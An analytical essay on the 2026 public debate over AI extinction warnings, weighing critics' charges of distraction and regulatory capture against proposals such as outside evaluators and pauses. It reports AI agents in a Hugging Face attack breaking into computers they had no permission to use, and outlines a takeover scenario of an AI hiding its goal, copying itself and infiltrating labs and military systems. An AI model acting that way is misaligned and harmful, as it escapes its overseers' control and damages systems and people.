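In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote that whatever executives believe, their warnings are "highly convenient" because they let the industry avoid dealing with damage that people already know about. She did not try to settle whether the warnings were true. She found the timing suspicious, because people of all political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms while the executives were getting extremely rich. But Coxon, who started the wave, said he was leaving the industry, and the executives spoke up only after his posts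 had spread. They may therefore not have chosen the timing, even if they found the subject convenient.

Two other critics thought people should worry about extinction too. Branko Marcetic wanted the Hugging Face attack investigated, but in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) he called the debate largely beside the point because AI was already dangerous. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but thought it was "stealing all the attention", as Mills (2026) reports in *Wharton's Mollick*.

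Proof that the danger is real would refute Seymour but not Mollick, who could accept Hubinger's 10% and still think that schools and jobs deserve more of the conversation than they get.

### War, schools and work

Marcetic took his most alarming example from a CNN report. In spring 2026 an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. American forces prepared to board the ship with guns drawn, and planes were already in the air when officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. One of CNN's sources said that AI had "almost started a war".

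Marcetic offered this as a present danger that people forget while they worry about superintelligence. But he also pointed out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten human survival. So his best example of a neglected harm is itself an existential risk, much like the Cold War false alarms that worried Alan Bundy. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously has more reason to care about that analyst's chatbot.

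In another of Marcetic's cases, a US attack killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. According to a Bloomberg report he cites, military staff had cut the time it took to choose targets from hours to minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from the company Palantir. They assumed Maven would catch any errors, but it did not. Sharkey had warned in 2009 about giving "dumb" machines a part in killing, and here the staff's trust in the tool did as much damage as the tool's limits.

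One such failure can clearly be terrible, but a few cases aren't enough to establish how often they happen. That would require the Pentagon to disclose how many of its reports and target lists rely on AI, and how many of those turned out to be wrong.

Marcetic writes that 95% of college students now use AI to write their essays or otherwise do their assignments. The Library Journal story he links to is about students using AI "with assignments", which could include asking a chatbot to explain a theorem, so the share who hand over whole assignments may be much smaller. He also blames AI for graduates' weaker memory and critical thinking, and researchers at MIT have called the habit "cognitive surrender". If 95% of students do use AI, its effect will be hard to measure, because the few who don't probably differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy studying.

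Mollick was most concerned about work. He wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them. He said there was "going to be an effect" on jobs, and that most chief executives he talks to do not want to fire everyone. Job losses, which critics contrast with speculation about the future, are therefore partly a forecast themselves. This forecast is much safer than one of extinction, since employers already use AI and have often replaced workers with machines. The two forecasts differ in degree, as Prunkl and Whittlestone said of near-term and long-term problems in general.

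### How much attention did the warnings take?

Mollick feared that if the panic became "it's going to kill us all", nobody would be able to talk about anything else. For a few weeks it may have felt as if that had happened. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and Ball recalls that the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon appeared on CNN and PBS.

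But people kept talking about other things. That same week, Lennard described opposition to data centres as growing, and New York had just restricted AI in its schools. The three articles Jacobin published about the warnings between 16 and 24 September all discussed harms that AI does now. Marcetic might have written about the Chinese ship anyway, because CNN had only just reported it, but the quarrel gave him a bigger audience. Something similar may have happened in 2023, when searches for Emily Bender rose after she attacked the pause letter.

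The 100 million views also don't measure how many people are worried. In Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, participants considered near-term harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Those experiments came long before Coxon's posts, though, and so much coverage may have changed some minds.

Researchers have an unusually good chance to test for distraction in the news, because the wave has a clear starting date. They could count stories about biased software, surveillance and working conditions in the two months before and after 8 September. If the number fell, and fell most in the newspapers that covered Coxon most, that would be better evidence of distraction than any count so far. They would need to count stories about data centres separately, because those were already becoming more common.

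### The replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

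Amodei's warning is of a catastrophic risk, not an existential one, but it is much more specific than Hubinger's. By September 2027 it should be clear whether the best agents have the hacking skills he expected.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying their misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can do these things, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable account of what the time would be for, but supporters of the 2023 pause may reply that the industry would have been better prepared if it had started earlier.

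Critics read the Hugging Face attack differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Staff who were paying attention could have shut the agents down at any time. Ball objected to saying that the agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts blame from the company to the software.

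He has a point about the language, but Mitchell's account and Amodei's are compatible. An open gate explains how a dog got out but not why it bit someone, and the owner is responsible for both. The words "had they been paying attention" also matter, because a company that can stop its agents but does not notice what they are doing has only limited control of them.

Leigh Phillips, writing from the left, answered left-wing sceptics in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). These sceptics often speak of "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that feeds on a product's hype and adds to it. Phillips admitted that earlier prophecies of doom had failed, including tiny robots that would turn the world into "grey goo" and a particle accelerator that would make black holes. But he pointed out that there is a real wolf in the story of the boy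 who cried wolf. His list of false alarms also included Y2K, the fault that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000, which is a doubtful example because programmers spent years fixing it beforehand.

Phillips quoted a good question from Nathan Robinson, the editor of the magazine Current Affairs, about how AI would kill everyone. "What's the mechanism?" Robinson wrote. Coxon's answer on CNN did little to explain it. Seymour described a mechanism in more detail, though he thinks it is a fantasy. In his account, a machine with the wrong goal hides that goal, copies itself to other computers, gets into laboratories and military systems, and pays people to do what it cannot. Each step needs its own evidence, as Winfield said of all such chains. The agents in July did an early part of this when they broke into computers they had no permission to use. Nobody has shown an AI system doing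 the later parts that would cause extinction.

### Taking AI out of private hands

Robinson's magazine, Current Affairs, published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, which uses the executives' own warnings against them. Its argument does not depend on the answer to Robinson's question. It holds that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it brings about extinction, and that people should ask why they are giving "ruthless private companies" such power over the future. It argues that executives who believe their warnings should not be building the product, while those who don't are misleading everyone, which gives people little reason to trust them with it.

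Executives' third answer is that somebody worse would build it if they stopped. Seymour noticed that this uses the risk to justify taking it. The answer also supports the magazine's case, because an industry in which no company can risk stopping is a good candidate for outside control. Coxon himself thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

Garrison Lovely reached a similar conclusion in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). He accepted that AI poses existential risks and argued that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. He counted extreme disruption of the labour market among those risks, using "existential" more broadly than usual. Phillips wanted to address the problem through trade unions and government regulation together.

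These writers treat the risk of extinction as another reason to complain about corporate power, not as a competing concern. But moving AI into public hands would not remove the danger. A government laboratory has no shareholders and could abandon a project without going bankrupt, but it might still race against a rival country. And in Marcetic's two worst cases, it was the US military that trusted AI too much. Public ownership would help most if it gave the authority to stop a dangerous project to people with no reason to want it finished before a rival's.

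### Who gains from the warnings?

Timnit Gebru, who had won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that claims of existential risk were overblown. She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as all-powerful while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

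The blogger Scott Alexander thought such theories were plainly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

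This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear to sell software. It does not show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, as Alexander claims, because that would require comparing the two groups' answers. He also mentions Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If warnings of doom were good marketing, LeCun would have as much reason as Amodei to issue them.

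A sincere belief can still be good for business, just as a locksmith who fears burglars can sell more locks by talking about them. Amodei has held his fears for a long time, but that does not rebut Lennard's argument that the talk was convenient whatever the executives believed.

Share prices are mixed evidence on whether the warnings are a sales pitch. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen amid the September warnings, whereas a sales pitch should raise them. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares, which had recently gone on sale to the public, rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. Investors may have liked the caution, or may have thought 14 days too short to matter much. Other news may also have moved prices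 on either occasion, so a proper test would compare Anthropic with other technology companies on the same days.

The proposed remedies are more revealing. Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, believed that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead.

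Karpf was particularly doubtful about Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators, such as METR, desks and passes inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He added that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will eventually apply for that person's job. This is a serious flaw in a voluntary scheme, but Amodei had also asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further by proposing principles for a law.

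Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted far more. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules. Sanders argued for action by pointing out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger.

| Measure | Who wants it | Cost to the companies |
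|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with desks at the company | Amodei and Altman | Some secrecy |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Anthropic, for itself | Two weeks per model |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for frontier companies | Two to three months per model |
| A research pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | The product they are racing to build |

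The measures that company leaders propose would burden them fairly little, so critics have good reason to examine the details. But the same fear of extinction is also a reason for the bill in the last row, which would be a disaster for the companies' plans. Executives can't control what other people conclude from their warnings. Anthropic's head signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but in November 2026 the Center called Anthropic unsafe in another statement. This is evidence against the view that the warnings are a sales pitch for Anthropic, because the Center is the best-known organisation behind them.

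Gebru's charge is therefore more convincing about the rules executives ask for than about the danger they describe. It would be stronger if Congress passed the companies' preferred rules and those rules also shielded them from lawsuits under existing law, and weaker if the companies accepted limits they had not designed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that competition, profit and resistance from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown. By early December the Sanders and Casar bill had not become law, and of the four measures in the table, only the voluntary ones were going ahead.
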